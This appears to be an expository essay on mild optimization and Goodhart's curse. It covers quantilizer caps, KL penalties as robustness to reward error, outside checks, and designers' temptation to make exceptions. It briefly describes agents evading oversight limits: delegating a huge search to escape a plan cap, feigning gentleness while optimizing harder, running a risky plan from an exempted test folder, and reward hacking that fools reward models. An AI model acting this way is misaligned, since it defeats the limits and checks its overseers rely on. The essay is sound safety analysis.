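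A hard cap on optimization does not use the agent's confidence estimate for each option. If 1% of the reference policy's choices contain an error the agent missed, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one of them at most 10% of the time, even if they all rank at the top. With q = 0.01, the bound rises to 100% and gives no protection.

The designer still has to estimate how common missed errors are. If 300 random checks find none, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with none found. These estimates can also be wrong, but Gillen notes that the agent never optimizes against the chance that the bound fails. The designer sets q before the search begins, so the agent cannot seek out options that make the bound look better than it is.

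The designer can still reintroduce the problem by choosing among proxies based on their error bounds. Suppose they test 20 proxies and use the one with the lowest bound. If each bound has an independent 5% chance of being false, there is a 64% chance that at least one is false, and a proxy is more likely to be chosen if its bound is too low.

A cap still leaves some selection for errors. Gillen agrees that his method slightly favours policies with overestimated values, but he expects this effect to stay constant as the proxy improves and the agent optimizes harder. In the earlier example with uniform scores, if a better proxy lets the designer halve q, the largest possible average loss even falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

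The cap must also work as the designer intends. Yudkowsky warns that Goodhart's curse may select for any loophole in the definition of mild optimization. For example, an agent limited to considering ten plans could ask another program to search a million plans and then count the result as one. Gillen mentions that a model trained to optimize gently might learn to appear gentle while optimizing harder. A limit that comes only from a model's lack of ability is no more dependable, because it weakens as models become more capable.

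An outside check helps if the search has no access to it. Suppose a check rejects 90% of the options with missed errors and accepts all the others. In the example with large errors and 100 options, the chance that a bad option is chosen and accepted falls from 63% to about 6%. But if developers rerun the search after each rejection until an option passes, the chance that the accepted option is bad rises to about 15%. With 1,000 options in each search, it is almost 100%, because nearly every search ends with a bad option and developers keep searching until the check misses one. To keep the check useful, developers need to find out why an option failed before they search again.

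### When nobody can judge the outcome

All of these replies are weaker when people can't tell good outcomes from bad ones. Gillen lists this among the most important problems for his approach, since training data can cover only outcomes that people are able to evaluate. Suppose reviewers rating computer programs approve every program with a certain subtle security flaw. The proxy learns to approve these programs too. They are close to the training data, so a distance rule treats them as safe. A held-out set of the reviewers' ratings contains the same mistake, so a generalization bound shows only that the proxy agrees with the reviewers. Adding reviewers who miss the same flaw doesn't help, because comparing reviewers can't reveal an error they all make.

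A hard cap on optimization keeps part of its guarantee even when the confidence estimate is wrong, because the quantilizer's bound also covers harm that nobody recognizes. But if designers can't measure how often the reference policy writes flawed programs, they don't know which q is cautious enough.

Outside checks also remain useful when the confidence estimate is wrong, if they rely on a different source of evidence. A reviewer may miss a security flaw that is later exposed by an automated attack, or by a thief who exploits it a year later. Waiting for actual harm to reveal a flaw is acceptable only if the damage is small or reversible.

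Gillen points out that generalization bounds guarantee almost nothing about situations with zero probability in training, so an agent has to rely on prior assumptions about which familiar situations they resemble. A distance rule may still detect that a situation is new, which is useful if the agent can hand over to a person, but the rule doesn't indicate which action is best.

A cap is also less helpful here than it is against unrecognized harm. It depends on knowing what people would do, and records of ordinary situations don't show what they would do in an unfamiliar one. If the reference policy is a trained imitator, it will still give probabilities in the new situation, but nobody has checked that they match what people would do. Gillen thinks progress might come from an extremely good understanding of the value-learning algorithm's prior, or of the internal variables on which the learned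 utility function depends. Nobody has either kind of understanding yet for large neural networks. A target that stayed accurate under any amount of optimization, which John Wentworth is looking for, would make most of these safeguards unnecessary.

### Pressure to make exceptions

A designer could respond to errors in the confidence estimate by making the agent much more cautious. Yudkowsky argues that enough risk aversion to cover every error might stop the agent from ever acting, or might be such a nuisance that the programmers would bypass it in cases that seem safe. The agent's optimization would then exploit any flaw in how they had defined those cases, which is an instance of Goodhart's curse.

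Suppose a software agent can finish a task with a careful plan that has a proxy score of 7 and a penalty of 1, or a risky plan that has a proxy score of 9 and a penalty of 5. Subtracting the penalties gives cautious scores of 6 and 4, so the agent chooses the careful plan. To reduce delays, its operators then remove the penalty for anything in the folder of test files, a change that looks harmless. If the agent can carry out the risky plan from a script in that folder, the plan's cautious score rises to 9 and the agent chooses it. Removing the penalty from one class of actions in effect rewards the agent for finding a way to put its plans in that class.

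Gillen calls his proposal a formal version of the cautious agent that Yudkowsky discusses. He believes it answers the worry that such an agent would never act, because the agent optimizes as much as its information allows. But optimizing heavily requires very high certainty about value, so he concedes that people will still be tempted to bypass the limit. Much of the temptation arises because operators who lower q see the higher proxy score immediately but may not notice the weaker guarantee for years.

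One commenter on Gillen's post warned that people would recognize the dangerous threshold only after crossing it, and saw this as a coordination problem. A better formula for q can't solve that problem alone. A designer who understands how theory determines q may leave q unchanged, but a competitor has a strong reason to ignore the theory if that wins customers.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) studies worst-case regret as an alternative to planning against an adversary, which can produce overly conservative solutions. Under certain smoothness conditions, the regret method is equivalent, to a first approximation, to choosing whatever did best on average in the data. In some problems, the two are exactly equivalent. A method that avoids excessive caution may therefore also lose most of the caution that was useful.

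*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on fixed data can increase reward hacking when a reasoning model later continues to learn online. Online, the policy maximizes the average score of several reward models and quickly finds answers that fool some of them. The paper approximates the damage as aβᵇ + c, where β is how conservative the earlier training was and a, b and c are positive. It concludes that small increases in β beyond the best value add disproportionate risk, but the formula implies this only if b exceeds 1.

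### Which errors does a penalty cover?

A designer needs to know which errors a method protects against, because too little caution leaves some errors unaddressed and too much tempts people to remove it. Nearly every restraint is optimal against some set of possible errors, as a commenter on Gillen's post observed, so the designer has to ask which set resembles the proxy's real errors.

Several papers prove versions of this equivalence, including *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021). *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) states that penalizing a policy is equivalent to being uncertain about its reward. The penalty equals the largest average error that any pattern of reward errors in the uncertainty set could cause under that policy. For example, suppose two answers score 1.0 and 0.8, and an adversary may lower the scores as long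 as the squares of the changes add up to at most 0.16. The policy with the highest worst-case average score then gives the higher-scoring answer 69% of the time. However, not every penalty is cautious, since *Optimistic Robust Optimization with Applications to Machine Learning* (2017) shows that some popular non-convex penalties correspond to assuming the best case.

For a KL penalty with coefficient β, the set consists of every error pattern X for which

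average of exp(X/β) under the reference policy ≤ 1.

This holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The mean of X/β − ln(π/π₀) under the policy π is therefore at most the logarithm of the average above, which is at most zero. The mean error under π is then at most β KL(π‖π₀), so the penalty covers it. The worst pattern in the set is X(a) = β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)). *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) uses this expression to map how far the reward of each action could fall in a small grid world without defeating the policy.

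The condition requires large overestimates to be exponentially rare. With β = 0.1, at most about one in 22,000 of the reference policy's choices may be overrated by 1 or more. With β = 0.5, up to 14% may be. A heavy-tailed error violates the condition for every β, which also shows why a KL penalty can fail against it.

In the earlier example of a language model with three possible answers, the proxy underrates the good and mediocre answers by 0.1 each and overrates the bad one by 0.6. The reference policy gives the bad answer 2% of the time. The table shows whether these errors are in the set that the KL penalty covers. The penalized score is the best policy's average proxy score minus the penalty at each β.

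| β | Average of exp(X/β) | Penalized score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 3,255 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

At β = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the errors fall within the set, so the penalized score is a safe underestimate of the true value. At β = 0.05, the errors fall far outside the set, and the penalized score is much higher than the policy's true value.

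*A Soft Robust Model for Optimization Under Ambiguity* proposes a guarantee whose strength varies smoothly across the set of possibilities, so a designer doesn't have to choose between full protection and none. Hahami and colleagues' robust score already works this way, because its adversary incurs a penalty for each nat of change to the distribution. The average reward under any altered distribution is at least the robust score minus the penalty for that alteration, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the alteration becomes more extreme.

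The average of exp(X/β) is easy to estimate in principle by comparing the proxy with the true target on random answers from the reference policy, but rare, large errors contribute most of the average. Someone who checked 100 answers would miss the bad answer 13% of the time, and would then see only small underestimates and conclude that every β is safe.
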